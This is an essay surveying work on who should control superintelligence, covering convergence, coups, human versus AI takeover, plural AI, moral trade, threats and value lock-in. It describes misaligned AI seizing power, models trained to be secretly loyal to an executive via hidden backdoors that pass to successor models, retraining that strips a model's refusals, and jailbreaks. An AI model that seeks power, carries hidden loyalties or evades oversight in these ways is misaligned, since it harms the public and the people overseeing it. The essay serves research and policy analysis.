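Pessimism about convergence seems to have the ugly implication that I should try to get as much power as I can, because nobody else's reflection would lead where mine does. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply by comparing a world in which almost nobody would converge with one in which a good share of humans, aliens and AIs would. They doubt the popular middle position, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, because they think shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone to such a small target.

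If there is no convergence and you start with a billionth of the world's power, a lifetime of successful scheming might multiply your share by a hundred. In their example, this raises the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be if you ruled everything. If there is broad convergence, the future is already worth much more to you, because other people will use it well. With Flourishing at 10%, raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 also adds a millionth, and they think one person's career could do better than that. So you should mostly act as though convergence is real and work on making the future better for everyone.

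This is less persuasive to someone with firm moral convictions, who would lose something they care about if they deferred to reflection that led elsewhere. And as Moorhouse and MacAskill admit in a footnote, the calculation works only for people who aren't already extremely powerful. A controller of superintelligence might already have most of the world's power. If nobody's views converge, they could lose up to half of everything they value by giving up half of that power. If everyone's views converge, they lose little by keeping it, as long as they reflect well themselves. Uncertainty about convergence therefore gives the controller a reason to keep power, even though it gives an ordinary person a reason not to seek it.

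## Control by one person, company or state

Nobody has most of the world's power today, so a sole controller of superintelligence would first have to gain that power. Until now, anyone who wanted to rule has needed soldiers to fire on protesters, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them could refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union gave up within three days, partly because commanders of elite units wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. AI could make such refusals irrelevant by doing the work instead.

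### How one controller could arise

The simplest way for one person to gain control is for AI to replace the people who might refuse to obey. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, whoever commands those systems no longer needs those people's cooperation. Much of this could happen legally. A president might automate one ministry after another to save money, and the state could end up with a workforce that obeys one person before anybody had planned a coup. A chief executive could likewise replace the researchers at an AI company, who could otherwise object or resign.

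Someone could also make AI systems secretly loyal to a few people. Suppose an executive has a model trained to behave normally until it gets a chance to help him take power. If the army and the ministries then adopt the model, they will unknowingly be using a system that is loyal to him. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) mentions that a backdoor inserted during training might be hidden even from the AI. If each generation of AI does most of the work of building the next, it might also pass on a hidden loyalty.

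A third possibility is that a few people have sole access to the strongest systems. If a company's newest AI is far ahead of anything its rivals or its government have, the company's leaders can get better help with strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks than anyone else. Others could gain this advantage by stealing the model's weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that such a thief would effectively be in the position of the model's designers, and that even the NSA and the CIA have had severe security breaches.

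Governments could require the AI systems in their armies and ministries to obey the law rather than a particular leader, and developers could train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power. Outside auditors could search models for hidden loyalties, and strict security could stop anyone from retraining a model unnoticed. Developers could give several independent bodies access to their strongest systems, so that a legislature or a court has advice as good as the president's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

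Agreements to share power may be possible only before the intelligence explosion, when governments don't know which of them will be ahead and so have a reason to sign. A government that had already won would be giving up power by signing.

Sharing access is also risky, because more people can then misuse the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrating power nor spreading it is automatically safe. It adds that concentration alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the ways of correcting it fail. With an AI-enabled coup, it's fairly clear why correction would fail, because those in control would no longer need the people who could object. Whether the result would be harmful depends on what the controller does next.

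### What a sole controller could get wrong

The 2021 post that named the governance problem lists many ways a world run by one decision-maker could fail. In most of them, the decision-maker wants the wrong thing, chooses badly despite good intentions, or is unable to act on a good choice.

The controller may want the wrong thing, most obviously if it isn't trying to do good. A less obvious case is a government that uses superintelligence only for ordinary purposes, such as faster growth and better hospitals, and eventually tells it to pursue them indefinitely.

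A controller with good intentions could still choose badly. One who is modest about their own judgement might hand the decision to a group that sounds reasonable, such as the United Nations, a legislature or all the world's adults. If they held a referendum on the use of space six months after superintelligence arrived, voters who had not had time to ask the AI about the options or think about its answers could choose something they would have rejected a few years later. A coalition of states could make a similar mistake by giving each member its own copy of the AI, which might seem the fairest option but would replace one decision-maker with many rivals.

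Whoever controls a superintelligence can be bound by deadlock or by earlier rules. Suppose twenty states control the AI together and their charter requires unanimous agreement. If nineteen want to study a question for longer but one vetoes the plan, the AI continues under default instructions written before anyone understood the stakes. A constitution meant to protect the future by stopping a tyrant from imposing one way of life might also forbid the best futures, because its drafters never imagined them.

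A controller who avoids all of these mistakes could still lose power to a faction with worse aims, especially if the controller is a loose alliance of groups with little in common.

The post warns that sorting failures this way may hide their common cause, which is that few people want what is best, so political pressure doesn't push towards it. Safeguards against coups might keep a tyrant out, but they don't address that cause and would do nothing about the hasty referendum or the veto.

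### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

Preventing one person, company or state from gaining sole control would be easier if AI were less obedient, but disobedient AI is also dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the AGI alignment dilemma. They define AGI as AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of thinking, so their argument applies to superintelligence.

Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a misaligned AI capable of overpowering humanity would have a reason to do so. If such an AI is aligned instead, the people it obeys can use it to overpower everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that nobody can be trusted with that much power.

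Some philosophers object to the argument about misalignment because they doubt that extreme power is much more useful than moderate power. An AI whose only goal is to win one chess game, for example, would have little use for it. The reply is that developers have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, for which more resources nearly always help, and that a vastly superior AI might be able to take over with very little effort or risk. Another objection is that an AI might act on a collection of habits from its training instead of consistently pursuing one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that any system that deserves to be called AI could plan, and would notice while planning that power is useful. They concede that AI with limited goals, or without a single coherent goal, may be less inclined to seek extreme power.

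The danger of misuse depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If it serves everyone whose interests matter morally, there is nobody left to use it against. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power for itself, but not reliable enough to carry out someone else's ten-year plan for world domination. An AI could also obey one catastrophic order and still be liable to take over later.

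Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore think there is a tradeoff rather than an inescapable dilemma, and that its severity depends on how developers align AI. They are more worried about the methods developers actually use. One common method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and another uses ratings from a second AI. A third, representation engineering, alters the activity inside the model and can make it more honest or less honest. All three can also serve bad purposes. A small amount of further training can also undo what a model learned before, so somebody could take an AI that served all of humanity and retrain it to serve one person.

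Developers have trained models such as GPT-4 to refuse some requests, even from the developers themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this protection unstable because the developers can retrain the model, and a government or an owner might force them to.

They admit that their argument is speculative and covers only a few techniques. Much of their evidence is about users who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Such tricks matter a great deal for terrorism but less for the governance problem, because a controller who can retrain the model doesn't have to trick it.

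#### Easing the tradeoff

Research on robustness is one way to ease the tradeoff. It aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable when conditions change or someone tries to manipulate it. A robust AI is harder to misuse, and the research doesn't need to give anyone finer control over the AI's goals. But if the developer chose those goals badly, a perfectly robust AI would keep them. Another option is AI control, which means monitoring and restricting an AI so that it can't do much harm even if it tries.

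Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more hope in social measures, because these seldom reduce one danger by increasing the other. A slower race between developers, outside risk assessments before a release, and legal liability for harm all give everyone more time to deal with both dangers. Publishing the weights of powerful models is an exception. It keeps a few firms from monopolising the technology and helps independent safety researchers, but it also lets anyone retrain the models for any purpose.

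They also want safety tests to cover misuse by a model's designers and by anyone who steals it, as well as by its users. This seems right, since the designers are best placed to take sole control of it.

Developers still have reason to work on alignment, because it can lower the total risk of catastrophe even while making misuse more likely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe 80% of the time and an aligned one leads to catastrophic misuse 30% of the time. If the chance of alignment is 50%, the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% from takeover and 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% from misuse, or 55% in total. If research raises the chance of alignment to 70%, the takeover risk falls to 24% and the misuse risk rises to 21%, for a total of 45%.

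The two catastrophes count as equally bad in that total. With these numbers, the extra alignment would do net harm only if human misuse were more than about 2.7 times as bad as an AI takeover.

### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

In a rough research note for Forethought from January 2025, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. An AI takeover here means misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, rather than acquiring it through fair deals with people. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, such a takeover would probably make the future much less good, so Davidson is comparing two bad outcomes.

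Davidson first argues that evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and that people still often gain from behaving badly when nobody is watching. But developers can watch an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour. He found the models of the time kinder, more patient and more honest than people usually are.

But we should compare the people and AI systems that would seize power, not the average ones, because most would never do so. Davidson first considers the possibility that only those with bad enough values would seize power. In that case, an AI takeover could be worse than a human one even if AI systems have better values on average, because we know much less about what their values will be. For example, suppose people's values average 50 on a scale where higher is better, with a standard deviation of 10, while AI values average 70 with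 a standard deviation of 30. If both follow a bell curve and only those below 30 seize power, the humans who do so average about 26 and the AIs about 16.

Davidson then rejects this reasoning, arguing that whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their ultimate goals are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI might have learned to care about human welfare but not to leave humans in charge. So if an AI takes over, that shows its training in obedience failed, but it is only moderate evidence that the AI has bad values.

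Davidson expects humans who seize power to be high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Some might be sadistic or vengeful, and he thinks an AI is less likely to be either. He also expects people to make more disastrous mistakes than an AI would, for example in handling threats from rivals, though they could avoid these by taking an AI's advice.

Davidson's main worry about his argument is that future AI systems may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. An AI trained this way might care mostly about getting things done, and could use the universe for something almost worthless to us. His observations about how nice models are date from around the start of 2025, so they are the part of the essay most likely to be out of date.

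#### The replies

One objection from readers of the Forethought essay on LessWrong was that neural networks often learn different goals from those their trainers intended, as when a system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Another reader replied that this shows AI may not adopt the goals we give it, but doesn't show that its goals will be incomprehensible, since a ruler is an ordinary object. The critic accepted the point but still suspected that people would find the accidental goals of more complex systems harder to recognise.

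The same critic argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead. If some people survive under a tyrant, things might eventually get better, but extinction rules that out. This seems to me the most serious objection to Davidson's conclusion, though it assumes the tyranny can end.

There was also disagreement about whether to compare the average human-controlled world with the average AI-controlled one, or to compare only close cases, where alignment only just succeeds or only just fails. The close cases matter more to someone deciding whether to work on alignment, because one more researcher makes a difference mainly in those. An AI that was almost aligned probably keeps some human values, so an AI takeover in those cases may be less bad than usual.

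One reader of Davidson's arguments concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that human takeover would probably be *better* than AI takeover. The essay doesn't estimate how likely extinction is under either kind of takeover, or how much a cruel ruler would differ from an indifferent AI, so readers with different guesses about these can easily reach opposite conclusions.

The risks of human takeover and AI takeover may also be hard to separate in practice. A person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because they can't easily ask the people they are trying to overthrow to check its work. An attempted human takeover could therefore give a misaligned AI its best opportunity to take power itself.

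### Would an ordinary person rule kindly?

Some people are much more optimistic about human rulers, and think that if one ordinary person got unlimited power, the result would probably be good. They agree that powerful people have often behaved terribly, but blame the struggle for power rather than power itself. A politician who is too kind to rivals tends to lose to one who isn't. Someone with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear from being generous. If they cared about others even slightly, they might care more over time, and let everyone live as they liked without restricting anybody else's freedom. On this view, it might even be safest for one person to have all the power, because that would end the competition.

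Davidson accepts part of this. A ruler with secure power and material abundance has fewer reasons to mistreat people, so someone who behaved badly to get power might behave better afterwards.

One sceptic guesses that more than half of people would be corrupted by such power or are already too cruel or self-absorbed to be trusted with it, and that more than half of the rest would mean well but make astronomically large mistakes. If both guesses are right, fewer than a quarter of people would use the power well. The sceptic is distinguishing good intentions from good decisions, which optimists tend to conflate. For example, a kind person might let everyone live as they please but never consider what should be done with the rest of the universe.

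The controller also won't be someone picked at random. The same sceptic guesses that traits such as psychopathy and narcissism might have five times the usual odds among people in charge of the projects that build such AI. If one person in 20 has such a trait, about one in five of the people in charge would have it. Selection of this strength doesn't refute the optimists, since four in five would still lack the trait. But selection for these traits is much stronger among people who deliberately seize control of the world than among those who happen to be running a successful company.

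### Does power corrupt?

The behavior of past rulers can't easily settle whether someone in control of a superintelligence would use it well, because powerful people might behave badly for several reasons, and not all of those reasons apply to someone who needs nobody's support.

| Possible reason | Would it apply to a controller who needs nobody? |
|---|---|
| Cruel people are more likely to seek power | Yes, if the controller sought it |
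| Rivals force people to be ruthless | On the way to power, but less once it is secure |
| Rulers have to reward their supporters at others' expense | Hardly at all |
| Having power makes people worse | Yes, and perhaps more than ever |

History offers examples for both sides. The Indian emperor Ashoka renounced wars of conquest after a bloody victory over Kalinga in the third century BC. Stalin's secret police executed nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, years after he had defeated his main political rivals. An optimist can say that Stalin still feared plots and so was never really secure. But if no ruler has been secure enough to count, no historical example supports the optimist either.

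The best-known psychological evidence that power corrupts is weak. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, psychologists recruited 24 young men and assigned them at random to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. Some of the guards became so abusive that the psychologists stopped the planned two-week experiment after six days. But recordings show that the staff had encouraged a guard to be tougher, so the guards may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. When psychologists working with the BBC ran a similar study with 15 men about thirty years later, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. We could learn little about absolute power from either study, even if it had been larger and better designed, because everyone knew they would soon go home.

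Experiments with money have a related problem. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that people often offer an even split, though another replied that this varies between cultures. But a proposer who fears refusal has a selfish reason to be generous, which a controller of superintelligence wouldn't have. When experimenters remove the right to refuse, people usually give less, though many still give something.

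Similar tests on AI systems are no more decisive. One commenter's impression was that Anthropic's Claude behaved more altruistically in simulated games than the median Western person, while most other models were about as altruistic as people or slightly less so. But the models had nothing at stake, since they had no use for the money.

Someone who no longer depends on other people could also be less restrained in harming them. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter noted that even Hitler protected his inner circle while murdering millions of other people, and suggested that he protected his inner circle because he needed them. The commenter thought it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI.

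The critic who had raised extinction replied that most of what people want beyond food and shelter, such as love, admiration or submission, comes from other people, and the dead can't provide it. The commenter answered that an AI could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human companion, so even a lonely dictator might not want people around. The critic guessed that most people would still prefer to get their emotional needs met by humans. Even if that is true, the dictator might not be kind, because, as both recognised, someone who wants something from other people may want them to cower in fear.

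## Control shared among many

If we can't trust anyone with sole control of a superintelligence, the obvious alternative is for many people to share control. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for co-founding OpenAI, arguing that if everyone has powerful AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest. Bostrom quotes him in the 2017 paper on openness but argues that wide access would reduce some dangers and increase others.

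### Openness and the number of controllers

When developers publish their algorithms and source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race between them becomes closer. A closer race makes a monopoly less likely, but it also makes it harder to pause for safety work and rules out safeguards that slow the AI down. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least until engineers find better safeguards. A developer in a close race would lose if it accepted that slowdown, but one with a long lead could accept it for a while and use the time to reach an agreement with the others.

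More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will be reckless. If each developer has a 10% chance (a made-up figure) of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a letter on 24 July 2026 calling for wider use of AI models that anyone can download and modify. Four days later, employees of leading AI companies published one asking the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier AI development. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* objects that both letters would leave the ownership of the most powerful systems unchanged. This is a useful warning against treating wide use as shared control, since a million people can run a modest model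 while five companies own the strongest ones.

By September, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all called for a slowdown. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Amodei thought the companies would need at least a waiver from competition law, because regulators might treat a joint slowdown as collusion. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, replied that companies can slow down without anyone's approval. Any one company can, but a company that slows down alone loses its lead to the others.

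Openness could even help a small group take control. Suppose the hardware for superintelligence already exists and only one idea is missing. If developers keep their work secret, probably only a large organisation can make all the necessary discoveries, but if they publish it, a few people in a garage might find the missing idea. If computing power is the bottleneck instead, Bostrom expects openness to favour whoever is already rich and powerful.

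### One authority, many voices

A singleton can be a democratic world republic as well as a dictatorship, so many people's wishes could shape the future under a singleton. If three rival dictators divided the world between them, there would be no singleton, but only three people's wishes would count. So someone can consistently oppose capture by a small group and want a singleton.

One reason to want a singleton is that some future technology may make destruction much easier than defence. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone can cheaply engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, but protecting against it is prohibitively expensive. If there were many independent powers, somebody would probably release it eventually, perhaps by accident or in the course of blackmail.

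Another reason is competition between digital minds. A company that can copy a digital worker has an incentive to keep copying it until the last copy earns only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. If one country passes laws to protect these workers, their owners can move them to another country almost instantly. Working conditions could then fall to whatever the least protective country allows, even if most people everywhere would prefer better ones.

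Bostrom tentatively concludes that, for someone who wants to minimise existential risk, a closer race would make the political problem worse on balance. The conclusion depends on how a singleton would form. A few powers may find it easier than a hundred to agree on a joint authority, but with only a few powers, the world is also closer to one of them taking sole control.

### The case for plural AI

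The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, argues instead for spreading control of AI widely. He compares a world with one ultra-powerful AI, built by trustworthy people who happened to get there first, with a "plural" world in which almost everyone can use powerful AI from many developers. He argues that plural societies have been more resilient and have done the most for people's freedom and wellbeing, while concentrated power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century. He thinks the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so he puts the burden of proof on those who would concentrate control. He accepts that a plural world would have accidents and malicious use.

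In *Plural AI* (2026), an interview, Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, compares AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. He cites Pope Alexander VI, who warned in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils and called for full control of the presses. Naam argues that wide access lets defenders secure their own systems, that competition between several companies already weakens monopoly, and that people could use their AIs to check one another's. He expects break-ins to get worse in the near term because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

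A reader of Naam's essay objected that diversity isn't automatically good, giving the example of a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Having many AIs may also be a weaker check than it seems. As Bostrom points out, AIs built from the same public code may share a flaw, and rivalry among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them.

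The historical argument provides good evidence about tyranny but weaker evidence about rivals with no authority above them. Successful plural societies have had courts and police, and the First World War began among several great powers, none of which dominated the rest. Naam also uses "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom does. Naam objects to a single AI that its builders chose for everyone else, and his objections don't obviously apply to an authority that billions of people run together.

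Even if Naam is right about safety and freedom, a plural world could fall far short of the best one. That depends partly on what groups with different values can achieve by making deals.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about deeply, and both think the world is better for it.

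People with opposing goals can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a group that campaigns for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. If the groups are equally effective, the donations cancel out, so both people would do better to give to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively. Rebecca would then think the two planned donations together were worth $500 to her cause. The deal would send $2,000 to Oxfam instead, so she should agree if she thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as at her own group.

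Deals like these are rare, and Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat. They could check on each other, or each set aside money that they would lose if they cheated. But Victoria also has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and no contract can settle that, because even Paul may not know. Partly for this reason, Ord doubts that moral trade could ever be worth as much as ordinary trade.

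### Two bargains over the galaxies

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider moral trade on a much larger scale. Suppose one group wants a good life in the Milky Way and has no use for other galaxies, while another wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings. The second group is a small minority and starts with 1% of everything. If they don't trade, the first group gets 99% of what it wants and the second gets 1%.

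If the minority gives up its share of the Milky Way in exchange for the other 20 billion galaxies, it gets 99.999999995% of what it wants, about a hundred times what it would have had without the deal. The majority gets everything it wants, which is slightly more than it would have had. But the majority could hold out for better terms, and the deal could fail altogether if its members care what happens in distant galaxies. Some might want to leave them wild, for example.

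The second bargain is much less promising. Suppose two groups each want every galaxy, one for blissful lives and the other for wise ones, and each thinks the other's plan is nearly worthless. Both views are linear, so if each group starts with half the galaxies, they have nothing to swap, because transferring a galaxy hurts one group as much as it helps the other. Each gets about half of what it wanted, which is only just enough for a mostly-great future by its own standards. With three equal groups, each would get a third, and none would have a mostly-great future.

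On average, sharing is no better for either of these groups than tossing a coin for the whole universe. Agreeing to share raises their expected value only by sparing them the losses of a fight.

The two groups could do better by creating a "hybrid good", such as a society of people who are both blissful and wise. If each group thinks such a society is, say, 80% as good as its own ideal, both can get 80% of what they want from the same galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrids will help much when both views are linear, because each view probably has a very specific best use of resources.

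This is why people with similar views may gain less from trade than people with very different ones. Suppose Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing, but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Claudia could give Annie more places to worship in exchange for help protecting forests. Annie and Bob have less to offer each other, because both want resources for worship and no act of worship can serve both gods. So a council of people who all want to maximise happiness, but disagree about which experiences are happiest, might find less to trade than a council of hedonists, environmentalists and monks.

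Some ordinary reasons for trade may weaken in an advanced civilisation. For example, investors with superintelligent advisers would disagree less often about what a company will be worth. But groups could still have reasons to trade if they want different kinds of star system, or differ in how soon they want things and how much risk they will accept. One group might take a galaxy that aliens may already have settled, if the price was low enough.

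### What trade requires

Trade can advance the right moral view only if somebody who holds it has something to offer. Sharing control makes that more likely, which is one of the best arguments for it. If each controller independently has a 1% chance of arriving at the right view (again a made-up figure), the chance that at least one does is 1% with a single controller, about 10% with ten and about 63% with a hundred.

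But each of a hundred equal controllers has only a hundredth of the resources. If value on the right view is proportional to resources and nobody trades, the expected share of the universe put to the right use is 1% however many controllers there are. Spreading control raises the expected value only if a small share is enough, either because it achieves most of the value possible on the right view or because the people who hold that view can trade for much more.

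Moorhouse and MacAskill make a rough guess about how much competition the holders of a linear view would face. If one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, they suggest that altruists might make up about one in a hundred people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. Altruists are overrepresented in this group because today they are unusually likely to care about what happens on a cosmic scale. This overrepresentation might shrink as everyone became richer, since other people who had satisfied their ordinary wants could start to want galaxies too.

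The parties also need agreements they can enforce. Superintelligence could make this much easier by making contracts practically unbreakable and letting each group send huge numbers of AI delegates to look for deals. But it may not solve Ord's second problem of trust. For example, a group could say it will settle a galaxy unless someone pays it to leave the galaxy wild, even if it never intended to go there.

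Finally, the majority must not ban what minorities value most. If everyone votes on what people may do with their own galaxies, voters could outlaw something that matters little to them but that someone else values more than anything else in the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to almost every country's ban on most recreational drugs. A society could be free in most respects and still forbid the best things because they seemed unnatural. People might also vote to show loyalty to their side, without thinking much about the question.

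People who aren't yet rich may agree to leave distant galaxies to others in exchange for health, security and a comfortable life. Once they have those things, they may want the galaxies too, and be much harder to satisfy. This gives people who care about the distant future a reason to bargain early, though if they do, they might bargain for the wrong things.

### Threats

Trade leaves both sides better off by their own standards, but a threat can leave its target worse off whatever they do. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If Bob refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well.

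Ord recognises a mild form of this problem, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. He thinks it could reduce the gains from moral trade but is unlikely to make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did harm. This argument is less reassuring about threats, because Alice can threaten Bob even if he never offers to pay anyone.

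Carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Suppose 99% of resources go to good things and 1% to carrying out threats. If the bad things count as much as the good ones, the future is worth 0.98 on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1. If they count a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. If 30% of resources go to carrying out threats, the value falls to 0.4 even when good and bad count equally.

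The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimates of the chance of reaching a mostly-great future through trade, depending on which view is right. The middle column assumes that people spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats.

| The right moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a limit, bads are subtracted from goods first, and bads don't weigh heavily | Likely | Likely |
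| The same, but bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has a limit, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value is linear | Unlikely without hybrid goods | Unlikely without hybrid goods |

Preventing threats matters most on views where a good future needs few resources but a small amount of harm can spoil it. On linear views, threats are an added danger, especially if bad things count heavily, but rivalry over resources could prevent a mostly-great future even without threats.

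Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out. People with the right values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. A law against threats might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all the powerful groups would agree to one or obey it. Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in much depth, but they think preventing them is worth a great deal of effort, even if it requires some sacrifice.

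### Conflict, competition and accidents

Powerful groups can also ruin the future without making threats. They might fight for revenge, to impose their way of life on others, or because each wants to be stronger than its neighbours. If two groups each want to be stronger than the other, no division of the galaxies would satisfy both.

Competitors can use up most of the value of a prize in competing for it. In a standard economic model of contests, each side's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends. Two equal rivals then spend half the prize's value between them, and ten spend nine-tenths of it. If galaxies belonged to whoever reached them first, groups might use much of their energy on getting there quickly. A group that preferred to travel slowly and spend more on its people's lives would lose the galaxies to faster groups.

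Accidents are more likely when rivals feel insecure and keep weapons ready for immediate use. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Superintelligent systems might make fewer such errors, but might also leave people less time to catch them. They could also interact badly with one another. Bostrom's example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because simple trading programs were reacting to one another.

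Superintelligent advisers might help rivals avoid most wars and wasteful races, because these nearly always leave both sides worse off than some deal they could have made instead. The advisers could find that deal, explain it and help to enforce it. This is a good reason to expect fewer wars caused by simple miscalculation.

It is a weaker reason to expect cooperation in general. A crisis might move too fast for anyone to negotiate, or people might reject a good deal out of pride. A government might forbid its AI to negotiate with foreign ones. The advisers might be unable to prove to one another that they were telling the truth. Technology that makes promises unbreakable could also make threats unbreakable. If two sides each commit irrevocably to attack unless the other gives way, each wrongly expecting the other to back down, good advice will come too late to prevent the attacks.

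The rivals could reduce these dangers by setting up a joint authority to enforce their agreements and forbid threats. If it were strong enough to do that everywhere, it would be a singleton of the kind Bostrom thinks many people could share. The rivals would then need some way to stop whoever ran it from taking control for themselves.

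## Fixing values too early

A joint authority that keeps the peace between rival powers needs rules that its own officials can't break. Until now, such rules have lasted only while people were willing to enforce them. AI could enforce a rule for millions of years, which is reassuring if the rule is good. But a controller who writes permanent rules soon after building a superintelligence, before anyone has worked out what a near-best future would be like, could permanently prevent that future.

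### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as an event that sharply reduces uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future, leaving far fewer possibilities with more than a trivial chance. In "global value lock-in", that feature is the values of the powerful. Before the event, powerful actors might end up with many different values, but afterwards all of them hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it.

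The world can keep changing after a lock-in of this kind. Suppose ten ideologies each have a 10% chance of ruling a million years from now, and then a war leaves only two that could, each with a 50% chance. The war has ruled out eight ideologies, but nobody knows which of the other two will win, and governments may rise and fall for centuries before one does. Human extinction would also be a lock-in event. So would many independent groups leaving for space, if that made it permanently impossible for them to coordinate.

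Ord described lock-in as making key aspects of civilisation's future almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because whether a change is possible depends on who would have to make it. For example, people designed to dislike change could vote for it on any day, but never would. They admit that their own definition also has a drawback, because it doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly imposes a favourite ideology from a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

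MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he prefers the phrase in the title. While drafting the essay, he found that the term "lock-in" confused people, and he thinks it can make them underestimate their influence. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily not have happened, if it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. Whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence could be such an effect, even if the winner's system of government later changes dramatically.

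### How an AI could enforce a constitution

Suppose that one power has come to dominate the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. MacAskill, summarising *AGI and Lock-in*, describes what it could do:

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AI the means to enforce it, either by letting it run the state or by designing all military and police AIs to obey the constitution and bring disputes to it.
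3. Store copies of the AI in many places.
4. Reload the original to check that the AIs doing the work still have the goals they started with.

An AI could preserve far more of what the drafters meant than a written text can. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AI could question the drafters about thousands of borderline cases while they were alive, and later work out what they would have said about new ones.

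Storing copies protects against accidents. If each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong before the next inspection, the chance that more than half of them go wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five and 1 in 3 million with seven. This works only if the copies fail independently, so they have to be far enough apart that one earthquake can't destroy them all.

But even a perfectly copied AI can change its mind. The AIs that run a society have to keep learning, and what they learn could shift their goals if those goals are mixed up with the rest of their thinking, as human goals seem to be. This is why the dominant power would reload the original AI. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

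The ghosts would need someone to explain the modern world to them, and the explanation could sway their judgement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest waking several copies of the original, giving them the facts in different orders, and letting them compare their conclusions. The institution could also reset its working AIs often, and use copies that have learned less to supervise those that have learned more.

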